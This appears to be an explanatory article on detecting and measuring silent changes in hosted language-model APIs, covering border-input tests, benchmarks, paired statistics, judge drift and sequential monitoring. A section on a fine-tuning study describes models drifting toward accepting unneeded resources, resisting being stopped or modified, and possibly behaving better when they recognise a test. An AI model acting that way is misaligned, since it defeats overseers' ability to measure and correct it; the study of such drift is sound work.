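*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method for detecting changes in endpoints that return only text. A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens are tied as the most likely first token of the reply. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, and at a low temperature nearly all replies then start with the token that has become most likely.

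Suppose the brace and "Sure" have equal logits, and an update raises the brace's logit by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the brace's probability rises from 50 to 50.25 per cent, a change that would take hundreds of thousands of replies to notice. At a temperature of 0.01 it rises to 73 per cent, and at 0.001 to more than 99.99 per cent. If the brace's logit had already been higher by 1, the model would have chosen the brace practically every time at these low temperatures, both before and after the update.

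The paper's main theorem makes this precise with a signal-to-noise ratio, which determines how well even the best possible test can detect a small change in the weights. With only two candidate tokens, the ratio simplifies to

SNR² = p(1 − p) × d² / T²

where p is the probability of the leading token, d is the amount by which the update changes the gap between the two logits, and T is the temperature. In a tie, p is 0.5, so the ratio is d²/4T² and grows without limit as T approaches zero. If one token leads by a gap g, then p(1 − p) shrinks roughly as e^(−g/T). This happens faster than 1/T² grows, so the ratio falls to zero. The theorem extends the result to a full vocabulary. With a single leading token, small changes become undetectable as the temperature falls, while with a tie, almost any small change in the weights becomes easy to detect.

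Rounding makes exact ties common in practice. To find border inputs, B3IT sends many one-token prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature, usually zero, and keeps those that produce more than one first token. When two tokens are equally likely, two attempts miss the tie half the time and three miss it a quarter of the time. Chauvin and colleagues calculate that three attempts per prompt is most efficient unless more than 75 per cent of prompts are border inputs.

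They searched 131 inexpensive endpoints from 34 providers and found at least one border input on 78 per cent of them. A border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for another, so each endpoint needs its own search. Leshin and colleagues note that a tester may also have to search again after an endpoint changes, because the old ties may have gone. Their monitor avoids these searches by using the same prompts for every endpoint and comparing the replies by energy distance, a measure related to the MMD.

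### False alarms from small samples

The simplest form of B3IT compares two sets of tokens, those that appeared in the reference replies and those that appear in the new ones. It reports a change if either set contains a token that the other lacks. If k tokens tie exactly and the tester has m reference replies and n new ones, the false-alarm rate is at most

k(1 − 1/k)ᵐ + k(1 − 1/k)ⁿ

For a tie between two tokens, this becomes 2 × (1/2)ᵐ + 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. With 50 reference replies, the first term is negligible. With three new replies, the second term is 2 × 1/8, or 25 per cent, which is the probability that three coin tosses all land the same way. Running this test every hour would produce about six false alarms a day. With 11 new replies, the bound falls to about 0.1 per cent.

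Misses are much less of a problem. If an update breaks a two-way tie completely, the new replies all start with the same token. The test could miss this only if all 50 reference replies had also started with that token, which has a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁵.

Extra replies help less when the tied tokens are not equally likely. If one token appears first 90 per cent of the time, there is still a 31 per cent chance that 11 new replies will all start with it (0.9¹¹). The bound does not cover this case because it assumes equal probabilities.

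In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues therefore measure how much each token's share of the replies changes, rather than whether a token appears at all. For each border input they calculate the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares of each token. They then average this distance over five prompts and can adjust the threshold they apply to the average. Five prompts with ten replies each proved more accurate than one prompt with 50 replies.

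Averaging the distance over several prompts makes a large value less likely to occur by chance, even with only three new replies per prompt. For example, take five prompts that each have two possible replies, each with a 50 per cent share of the reference sample. The distance for a prompt is 0.5 if its three new replies all agree and 0.17 if they split two to one. On an unchanged endpoint, the three replies to a prompt all agree with probability 1/4. The average reaches 0.5 only if this happens on all five prompts, which has a probability of (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1 per cent.

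### Accuracy and cost on TinyChange

To compare detection methods, a researcher needs changes of known size. The logprob-tracking paper introduced TinyChange, a benchmark made up of altered copies of an open model. Some copies receive extra training, of all the weights or through LoRA adapters. Others have a fraction of their weights removed or random noise added to them. The smallest changes are a single training step on one example and the removal of one weight in 1,024.

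In that paper, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 copies of each of five models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each test compared ten replies per prompt from the original with ten from a copy. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a test scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The algebra test tracks a model's accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions.

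| Method | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra test | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

Logprob tracking and the algebra test have the same accuracy to within the uncertainty, but their costs differ by a factor of more than 2,000. These costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and one reply per prompt each hour, so a tester would need ten hours to collect enough replies for one test like those in the benchmark. Running a complete test every hour would cost about ten times as much with any of the three methods.

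Logprob tracking reliably detected the change when one weight in 1,024 was lost. The algebra test did so only when about one in 16 was lost, and Model Equality Testing only when half were. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA training. One step of it moved the weights of one small model about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary training did.

The B3IT paper used a harder version of TinyChange, with nine models of up to 9 billion parameters and much smaller amounts of pruning and noise. It also used 50 reference replies per prompt, so its scores are not comparable with those in the table. With five prompts and three new replies to each, B3IT had an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for a complete test every hour. The best other text-only method, a version of Model Equality Testing at a temperature of zero, had an AUC of 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. Logprob tracking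 did somewhat better than B3IT where logprobs were available. After a single step of ordinary training, B3IT's AUC was 0.87.

Model Equality Testing is still useful despite these results. TinyChange consists of small changes to weights, which suit methods that use only the first token. Model Equality Testing compares whole replies, so it can use the shop's own emails and detect changes that appear only later in a reply.

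### Changes found on live services

For more than four months in 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers. Some endpoints joined late or left early, so the total observation time was 42.8 endpoint-years. Each hour, they compared the latest 24 replies with the 24 before them. To limit false alarms, they counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

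They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint-year. Two of the 37 appeared on both a free and a paid endpoint for the same model, so there may have been only 35 separate events. The table shows some of the providers.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoint-years | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 13.0 | 0.8 | 71 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 14 |
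| Nebius | 7 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 36 |
| Lambda | 6 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 18 |
| xAI | 1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 6.9 | 0 | 19 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with published weights, whose users might expect the most stability. The strict rule would have missed small shifts, and it made changes harder to detect on endpoints whose logprobs normally fluctuate a lot. The finding of zero changes for OpenAI therefore means that no large, sudden shift appeared in the first token of replies to "x".

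In the shorter B3IT study, Chauvin and colleagues queried 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They again used five prompts and three replies to each where they had enough border inputs. They counted a change when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition.

One of the eight changes matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a newer model twice the size. Two other changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected its own requests for that model on January 23, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that the other two hosts may have made a similar switch, but they have no direct evidence.

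B3IT detected eight changes in about 3.3 endpoint-years, nearly three times the rate in the logprob study. The two studies used different endpoints, methods and rules for counting a change, and the B3IT sample included only endpoints with at least one border input, so the higher rate does not show that endpoints became less stable.

### Changes that the tests can miss

An endpoint must return logprobs for logprob tracking and show the first output token for B3IT. Two Amazon Bedrock endpoints for OpenAI's gpt-oss models hid the model's reasoning, which included the first token that B3IT needs. A provider can also unintentionally make the tests more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, but not through its own API.

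Some changes don't affect the first token. A provider could shorten replies at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, and the first token would stay the same. The faulty parser that discarded Kimi K2's tool calls probably wouldn't have changed the answer to "x" either.

A dishonest provider could recognise the probes, because an hourly request containing only the letter "x" is conspicuous, as are repeated requests to pick a colour. The provider could return stored logprobs for them, or send them to the genuine model while a cheaper one answered all other requests. Chauvin and colleagues argue that the inconsistency might be discovered elsewhere and would then damage the provider's reputation more than the original change. Probes that resemble the shop's real emails would be harder to identify, but they cost more.

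Testers may also face legal limits. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine model developers had terms of service that could restrict benchmarking. Cohere's restricted it explicitly, while the other five had broader clauses about competing products that could cover it.

### A change without a cause

These tests can show that outputs have changed, but not why. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor detected a change at the host Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. Providers rarely give such confirmation. When the logprob study's researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

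Public records seldom show whether an endpoint has changed. Eight of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's survey published release notes, but these mostly covered new models and prices. Only three or four (the paper gives both numbers) documented changes in the behaviour of existing versions.

A detected change may also make no practical difference. For one model at Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer. A test that can detect one step of training will also detect many differences that no customer would notice, and a larger sample makes smaller differences statistically significant. The p-value measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of its effect. In Gao and colleagues' audit, differences in MMD explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in how far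 endpoints differed in accuracy on programming tasks.

An alarm is therefore a reason to run a more expensive test on the work that matters. The shop could send its saved emails through the endpoint again and check that the refund decisions are still right and the parser still accepts the records.

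## Measuring how far behaviour has moved

To find out whether a detected change has made the assistant's decisions worse, and by how much, the shop has to measure the behaviour it cares about before and after the change. It also has to check how much that measurement varies when nothing has changed.

### Choosing behaviours and writing probes

An average score can hide a large change in one behaviour, so each behaviour should be scored separately. In a pilot run, Kaplan fine-tuned a small model on harmful medical advice and tested seven kinds of behaviour. The overall score fell by 2.6 percentage points, which was within the noise, but the rate at which the model declined power or resources it did not need fell by about 18 points. Picking the largest shift in a pilot tends to exaggerate its size, so Kaplan wrote new questions for the main study and found a fall of 12 points.

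The probes should also resemble the real work, because the same change can harm one task far more than another. Kaplan showed this in an earlier paper, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), by rounding a model's weights to three bits. A language model acting as a judge rated the output from 1 to 7. Ratings fell by 0.1 points on arithmetic word problems and 1.1 on multi-step maths.

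Questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong are little use for detecting small changes. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama-3.1 8B ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and found 5,604 whose outcome never varied. Removing these cut the test nearly in half, but the remaining questions still accounted for 86 to 89 per cent of the outcomes that changed in two lower-precision versions of the model. The shop could trim its saved emails in the same way, though it would then miss a fault that affected only the emails the model had always handled correctly.

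A program can check refund decisions and record formats against known answers. Only qualities such as tone need a human grader or a judge.

### The noise floor in practice

Before comparing June with July, the shop should measure its noise floor by running the June system twice on the same probes. Kaplan points out that the expected difference between the two runs is zero, however biased the judge is, because the runs are interchangeable. In the earlier study, two samples from an unmodified model differed by 0.05 rating points over 220 prompts, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.18 to +0.08.

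Kaplan also tested a faster way of generating text that, in exact arithmetic, leaves the model's output distribution unchanged. Any difference in the distribution would therefore point to a software fault. During development, this check caught two defects that would otherwise have looked like losses of quality.

Kübler and colleagues measured the noise in answers marked right or wrong, using 25,282 questions. Rerunning Llama-3.1 8B with the same command changed 1.3 per cent of the outcomes. Using another engine, another type of chip or fewer GPUs changed 2.4 to 2.8 per cent. Accuracy moved by no more than 0.14 points because the gains and losses nearly cancelled, so a count of changed outcomes is poor evidence of a decline in accuracy.

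Two runs on one machine can understate the noise across a fleet. In Kaplan's later study, readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between rented servers. Customers who cannot choose which replica they use should spread the repeated runs over enough time to reach several replicas.

### How many trials a three-point fall needs

Suppose the assistant handles 80 per cent of emails correctly and an update lowers this to 77 per cent. If the shop uses different emails before and after, the number it needs on each side is

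n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, and z₂ is 0.84 for a power of 80 per cent. Then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.16 + 0.1771) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900

The shop needs about 2,900 independent trials on each side, or nearly 5,900 in all. Because the formula divides by the square of the fall, detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many trials. The Python library *evalci* (2026) automates this kind of calculation.

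An evaluation with 500 questions on each side would detect the three-point fall only about a fifth of the time, so an ordinary evaluation could easily miss a loss like the 3 per cent one in Claude Code in 2026. Detecting a change in rare behaviour also takes large samples. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4 per cent from one of 0.9 per cent takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version.

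### Comparing in pairs

The shop needs fewer trials if it sends the same emails before and after the update. Some emails are hard for both versions, and comparing the two versions' results on each email removes that variation. The comparison then depends only on the emails whose outcome changed. If accuracy has stayed the same, a changed outcome is as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Kübler and colleagues base their test on this, using a one-sided version of a method that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947.

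For example, suppose that out of 1,000 emails, 80 go from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by 3 percentage points. If the 130 changes were independent and equally likely to go either way, the probability of at least 80 going from right to wrong would be about 0.5 per cent, so this is good evidence of a real fall. If the shop ignored the pairing and compared only the two totals, the corresponding probability would be about 5 per cent.

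The required number of emails now depends mainly on f, the share whose outcome changes:

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² × f / (p₁ − p₂)²

If f is 10 per cent, the shop needs about 870 emails, each answered once by each version. If f is 4 per cent, it needs about 350. If the two versions' outcomes on an email were unrelated, f would be about 34 per cent and pairing would save nothing.

Kübler and colleagues used pairing to detect a fall of 0.79 points in Llama-3.1 8B after they reduced the precision of its cache and attention calculations. A result this uneven would occur by chance about twice in 100,000 tests, yet the model would have passed under a rule that ignored losses below 2 points. They also flagged a fall of 0.29 points in a larger model, on weaker evidence (a p-value of 2.5 per cent on the pooled data). They flagged a model if any of three tests gave a p-value below 5 per cent, which could raise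 the false-alarm rate to as much as 15 per cent.

Repeating each question helps as well. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that includes the number of attempts:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the difference to be detected, n is the number of questions, and K is the number of attempts at each question. The term ω² measures how much the true difference between versions A and B varies from question to question. The σ² terms measure how much each version's score varies between attempts at the same question. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, raising K from 1 to 10 lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

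The gain from repeating questions depends on whether results vary more between attempts or between questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that variation between attempts was usually larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference had to reach 11 points to be significant with one attempt per problem and no pairing. Pairing alone lowered this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over repeated attempts lowered it to between 2 and 4.

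If the shop cares only about a fixed list of emails, it can ignore variation between them and test each one more times. The result would show whether the assistant had changed on those emails, but not how well it would handle new ones.

### Paraphrases of one question

Six wordings of one email do not provide six independent pieces of evidence, because an assistant that misreads one will often misread the others. If there are m wordings and the correlation between their results is ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

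design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With six wordings and a correlation of 0.4, the design effect is 3, so 3,000 replies carry as much information as 1,000 independent ones. Kaplan found design effects of up to 3 among paraphrases. Miller reports a larger effect on a reading test with many questions per passage, where the correct standard error was three times the naive one, which is a design effect of 9.

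The remedy is to treat each original email, with all its wordings, as one unit. If the shop has 30 emails, software draws 30 at random with replacement, keeps every wording of each, and recalculates the difference between June and July. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95 per cent of the results form the confidence interval.

### When the test finds no change

A negative result is more useful if the shop states what it rules out. To do this, the shop calculates a 90 per cent confidence interval and reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the interval. A 90 per cent interval corresponds to testing each side separately at 5 per cent.

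Suppose 55 of 1,000 emails go from right to wrong and 45 from wrong to right. Measured accuracy falls by 1 point, with a standard error of 1 point, and the interval runs from a fall of 2.6 points to a rise of 0.6. If the shop had decided beforehand that only changes of 3 points or more mattered, it could treat the two versions as equivalent. If it had chosen 2 points, it would need to test more emails to decide.

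In the earlier study, Kaplan set the limit at 0.3 rating points before the run. A four-bit version of the model met it, but the three-bit version did not. With 220 prompts, the overall 95 per cent interval was about ±0.11 points, and narrowing it to ±0.05 would take about 1,100 prompts.

A test should also detect a loss that is known to exist. Kaplan included two versions of the model that skipped some of its layers and had shown a loss of quality in earlier tests. The judge ranked them correctly, but the losses were about twice as large as predicted, probably because the new run included harder problems and used random sampling.

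### Kaplan's study of fine-tuned models

Kaplan's later study (October 2026) applies these methods to drift caused by fine-tuning. It reviews an earlier experiment by Betley and colleagues in which training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly on unrelated questions. Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. A business that fine-tunes a model for customer service could therefore change its other behaviour unintentionally.

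Kaplan tested two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase. Three sets of probes, called batteries, covered different tendencies:

- Self-interest: whether the model declines resources, access or influence that its task does not require (30 questions, each in six wordings).
- Oversight: whether it accepts being stopped or modified (30 questions, each in six wordings).
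- Harmful requests: whether it refuses them (35 questions from an existing benchmark).

Each model was fine-tuned on 6,000 medical questions, with the share of subtly harmful answers varied from none to all. It was then compared with the same model trained only on correct advice, because fine-tuning itself has side effects. Training on correct advice lowered Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points, and Qwen's by 31 points with reasoning off.

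Every version answered each probe twice, and another language model classified the replies. In 40 comparisons between a version's two sets of answers on self-interest, the sets typically differed by about 3 points, with no consistent direction. The 95 per cent interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40, the number expected by chance. In the main self-interest comparisons, the classifier accounted for 2 to 16 per cent of the noise and the models' randomness for 73 to 96 per cent, so adding questions would improve precision more than improving the classifier.

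That small share applies only to one fixed classifier. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examined how much a safety score would vary if other judges had graded the replies. With a panel of three judges, differences in their average strictness accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance, and their disagreements about particular items for another 16.7 per cent. The two results are compatible because a comparison over time with one judge can avoid the differences in strictness that would affect an absolute score.

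A self-interest shift had to reach about 3 points for Kaplan's test to detect it 80 per cent of the time in Qwen with reasoning on, and about 6.5 to 11 points in Qwen with reasoning off and in Llama, whose answers varied more. Shifts on harmful requests had to reach 11 to 23 points. The table shows the changes in the rate of acceptable self-interest answers, in percentage points, and the share of harmful answers to new medical questions.

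| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, Qwen with reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Self-interest, Qwen with reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Self-interest, Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen with reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
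| Harmful medical answers, Qwen with reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

### What reasoning hid

With reasoning on, Qwen's answers showed no detectable shift until the harmful share reached 90 per cent. At 75 per cent, the equivalence bound was a tight 3 points, but when Kaplan switched reasoning off, the same weights gave acceptable self-interest answers 30 points less often. An equivalence bound therefore applies only to the settings tested. An operator who checks a fine-tuned model with reasoning on and later switches it off to save time could expose customers to untested behaviour.

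The model's activations had also shifted. When 75 per cent of the training data was harmful, a reading associated with seeking power had moved 71 per cent of the way to its value when all of the data was harmful. However, training on correct advice had already moved this reading about twice as far as the harmful advice then did, so a shift in activations is not evidence of harm without a harmless fine-tune for comparison.

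A small amount of reasoning hid most of the shift in the answers. At a harmful share of 75 per cent, the fall on self-interest was 21 points without reasoning and 5 points after at most 256 tokens of reasoning. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with repeated dots or a repeated sentence, the fall was about 15 points, although it is uncertain whether this filler had a real effect.

This may be because the training examples contained no reasoning and so mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also give the model's original safety training more influence. Qwen showed little sign of reasoning towards a bad answer and then concealing it, since fewer than 2 per cent of its self-interest replies combined unacceptable reasoning with an acceptable answer.

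The pattern needs testing on other models. Kaplan induced the drift deliberately in two models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and did not test any provider's updates. Kaplan did only one training run for most of the harmful shares, including the 90 per cent share, where the shift first appeared with reasoning on. Those runs also used different servers from the run they were compared with, which could account for up to about 3 points of the difference. In the main tests, Kaplan discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again, which may have hidden some drift.

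The probes were also easy to recognise as tests. Two judges rated how likely they were to come from a test, giving an average of 6 out of 7, and a model that behaves better when it recognises a test could pass them. Among the self-interest questions, answers did not drift less on those that looked more like tests. This gives some reassurance that test recognition did not hide accidental drift, but little about a model that deliberately hides its behaviour.

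### When the judge changes

A judge is usually a model behind an endpoint, so it can drift too. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, describes ChatGPT grading the same eight saved replies with three versions of the judge's prompt. With the original prompt, all eight replies failed the format check and the average score was 0 out of 10. With the next two, none failed and the averages were 8 and 10. The sample is tiny, but the replies were the same each time, so the improvement came entirely from the grading.

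The wording of the probes matters just as much. In the same study, 8 of 48 replies broke the required format when the prompt stated it, and 34 did when the prompt only implied it. The study recommends keeping the versions of both prompts fixed and never pooling scores from different versions of a judge.

Changing the judge can also produce smaller shifts that look like real drift. When Li (2026) replaced one Gemini model with another as judge in *Who Drifted*, average scores on a scale from 0 to 1 changed by between −0.01 and +0.07, depending on the criterion. Giving the original judge a stricter prompt lowered its scores for summaries by 0.10 to 0.23. A team unaware of the new prompt would have concluded that its summaries had become worse. A more lenient judge could hide a real decline.

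Li's remedy is a set of anchors, fixed replies that people have already graded. An update to the product cannot alter them, so if the judge's scores for them change, the judge has changed. Detecting a small shift requires enough anchors. With 50 anchors, the method detected the change of model in only 7 per cent of simulated runs. With 200 anchors, and the judge rescoring them four times as often, it detected the change in every run on one dataset and in 83 per cent of runs on another.

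*MOSS* (2026), a system for monitoring search and recommendation, records the judge's identity with every set of scores. This helps with announced changes to the judge, but not with silent ones. The shop can avoid much of the problem by keeping every reply and having one judge grade the June and July replies together, in mixed order, on the same day.

### Whether a constant judge's biases cancel

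Kaplan argues that measuring drift does not require a judge more capable than the model it grades. If the judge has the same biases before and after a change, they cancel in the comparison. The judge still has to understand the task well enough to grade it, and it cannot detect a change that lies entirely within its blind spots.

For a bias that adds the same amount to every score, the cancellation is exact. For a judge that marks replies right or wrong, it is only partial. Let θ be the true success rate, q₁ the share of right replies that the judge marks right, and q₀ the share of wrong replies that it marks wrong. Then

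judged rate = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

If q₁ and q₀ stay constant, subtracting the rates before and after the change gives

judged change = (q₁ + q₀ − 1) × true change

An unchanged system still shows zero change on average, as Kaplan's self-comparison requires, but the judge understates any real change. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an example where q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7. With that judge, the shop's fall from 80 to 77 per cent would appear as a fall from 78 to 76.2 per cent. To detect this fall with unpaired emails, the shop would need about 8,600 trials on each side instead of 2,900.

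The argument fails when the judge makes different errors on the two sets of replies, which can happen even if the judge itself has not changed. An update that makes the assistant more polite might lead a judge to overlook more wrong decisions. The resulting error in the measured change is the difference between the judge's net errors after and before:

judged change − true change = b_after − b_before

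Here b is the share of replies that the judge wrongly marks right, minus the share it wrongly marks wrong. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) reports such an error in a test of whether follow-up prompts made models invent facts about nonexistent things. An automatic scorer measured a 9.3-point rise in the rate of invented facts under one prompt compared with a neutral one, but a separate language model used as the reference measured a rise of only 2.3 points, which could have been chance. The scorer had an F1 of 0.916 against the same reference in a separate check, so good overall accuracy did not guarantee an accurate comparison. The reference model's own errors may explain part of the gap.

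*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) checked LLM judges against an answer key. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two judges rated Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points behind because both were much worse at grading its answers. The study compared two different models, but an update that changes how a model writes could cause the same problem when comparing its old and new versions.

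People can grade a sample of replies to estimate the judge's error rates, and the shop can then correct the judged rate p:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

The sample must include replies from both June and July. When Fiedler applied one set of error rates to both models, the estimates became even worse, at −33.0 and −21.8 points. The most robust method used separate human grades for each model and got the direction right, but it overestimated Gemma's lead at 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8. On Gemma's biology answers, q₁ + q₀ − 1 was only 0.09 for one judge and 0.18 for the other, where 0 means the judge is no better than guessing. If a judge is that poor on either month's replies, the shop should have people grade enough replies to compare the two months without the judge.

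## Monitoring over time and limiting exposure

The shop can compare July's replies with June's, but a fault that starts just after the comparison could do harm for weeks before the next one. Testing every hour would shorten the delay but produce many more false alarms, because every repeat of the test adds another chance of one.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Suppose the shop tests its endpoint every hour with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, and nothing changes all day. If the 24 tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

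1 − 0.95²⁴ = 0.71

A provider that tests 1,000 replicas every hour runs 24,000 tests a day. Even at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it would get about 240 false alarms a day, and its engineers would soon stop reading them.

Li tested a common way of monitoring a judge model's scores, which is to run a 5 per cent significance test on the most recent ones each time a new score arrives. The judge repeatedly rescored anchors, which are fixed replies that people had already graded. In streams where nothing changed, the test raised a false alarm 75 per cent of the time on one dataset and 67 per cent on another. On the first dataset, the alarm came before the change in 16 of the 60 streams that did contain one.

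A stricter threshold is enough if the number of tests is known in advance. For 24 hourly tests, dividing 5 per cent by 24 gives a threshold of 0.21 per cent per test, which keeps the chance of a false alarm that day to at most 5 per cent. But a monitor runs indefinitely, so the total number of tests is not known. This method also judges each test separately and doesn't combine evidence across them. Three consecutive hours with a p-value of 0.01 would raise no alarm, although together they are much stronger evidence than any one of them.

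### Accumulating evidence with CUSUM

The statistician E. S. Page published a way to accumulate evidence in 1954, now known as CUSUM, for "cumulative sum". *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same approach to language models. It argues that even a complicated system can often be summarised by one score at each point in time, and that an operator can then watch the scores for a shift. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, write CUSUM as

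Mₙ = [p₁(xₙ) / p₀(xₙ)] × max(Mₙ₋₁, 1)

Here xₙ is the newest observation, p₀ is its probability if nothing has changed, and p₁ is its probability after the change. M starts at 0, and the operator raises an alarm when it reaches a chosen threshold. (Taking logarithms turns the product into the sum that gives the method its name.)

Suppose the shop's parser normally rejects 2 per cent of replies, and the shop wants to detect a rise to 10 per cent. Each rejected reply multiplies M by 0.10/0.02 = 5, and each accepted one multiplies it by 0.90/0.98 = 0.918. With a threshold of 100, three rejections in a row trigger an alarm (5 × 5 × 5 = 125), and so do four within 25 replies.

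The term max(Mₙ₋₁, 1) stops a long good record from hiding a new fault. Without it, 1,000 replies with the normal 20 rejections would shrink M to about 10⁻²², and M would return to 1 only after 32 rejections in a row.

False alarms still happen, but the operator can choose how rare they should be by setting the threshold. Shin and colleagues show that the average run length, the mean number of observations before a false alarm, is at least as large as the threshold. A threshold of 100 therefore guarantees an average of at least 100 replies before a false alarm, and the true figure is often higher. If the shop receives 1,000 emails a day, a threshold of 30,000 guarantees an average of at least a month. Raising the threshold delays detection only modestly, because the delay grows with the threshold's logarithm. After a rise to 10 per cent, M takes roughly 55 replies to reach 100 and 120 to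 reach 30,000.

### Turning p-values into e-values

CUSUM in this form needs both probabilities. The shop knows how often its parser rejects a reply, but it doesn't know the probability of every possible reply, and it can't know what the next fault will look like. E-values avoid this problem. *E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) defines an e-value as a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. The CUSUM factors are e-values, since 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 0.918 ≈ 1.

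An e-value is like the return on a $1 bet that something has changed. If nothing has changed, the bet makes no profit on average, so the chance that it returns $100 or more is at most 1 in 100. A large return is therefore evidence of a change.

A tester who already has p-values can convert them. Vovk and Wang give a family of formulas, e = κp^(κ−1) for any κ between 0 and 1, and κ = 1/2 gives

e = 1 / (2√p)

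This conversion is valid because p-values from an unchanged system are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the formula averages exactly 1 over that range. A p-value of 0.25 becomes an e-value of 1, which is no evidence either way. A p-value of 0.05 becomes 2.2, and 0.01 becomes 5. If three successive p-values are 0.01 and each is valid given the earlier ones, their e-values multiply to 125, which exceeds a threshold of 100.

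If the tester multiplies every e-value from the start, the chance that the product ever reaches 100 on an unchanged system is at most 1 per cent, however long the monitoring lasts. But the product tends to shrink while nothing happens. After 100 uneventful comparisons it would typically be about 4 in a billion, and the tester would then need about 15 p-values of 0.01 in a row instead of three. Shin and colleagues therefore use e-values in place of the probability ratio in CUSUM:

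Mₙ = eₙ × max(Mₙ₋₁, 1)

In exchange, the guarantee is weaker, because a threshold of 100 no longer limits the chance of ever having a false alarm. It only ensures an average of at least 100 comparisons before one, or about four days of hourly tests. For the provider with 1,000 replicas, a threshold of 24,000 would limit false alarms to about one a day. A replica with a p-value of 0.01 every hour would then trigger an alarm after seven hours instead of three.

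A permutation test's p-value needs a correction before it is converted to an e-value. If the p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one, it can be zero, which the formula converts to an infinite e-value. Adding 1 to both the number of these shuffles and the total number prevents this. With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is then 1/1,001 and the largest e-value is about 16, so no single comparison could pass a threshold of 100.

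### When comparisons share a baseline

Multiplication is valid only if each e-value averages at most 1 *given all the earlier ones*. For p-values, *Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values* (2024) gives the matching condition, in which Pₜ is the p-value at time t:

P(Pₜ ≤ x, given everything before t) ≤ x, for every x from 0 to 1

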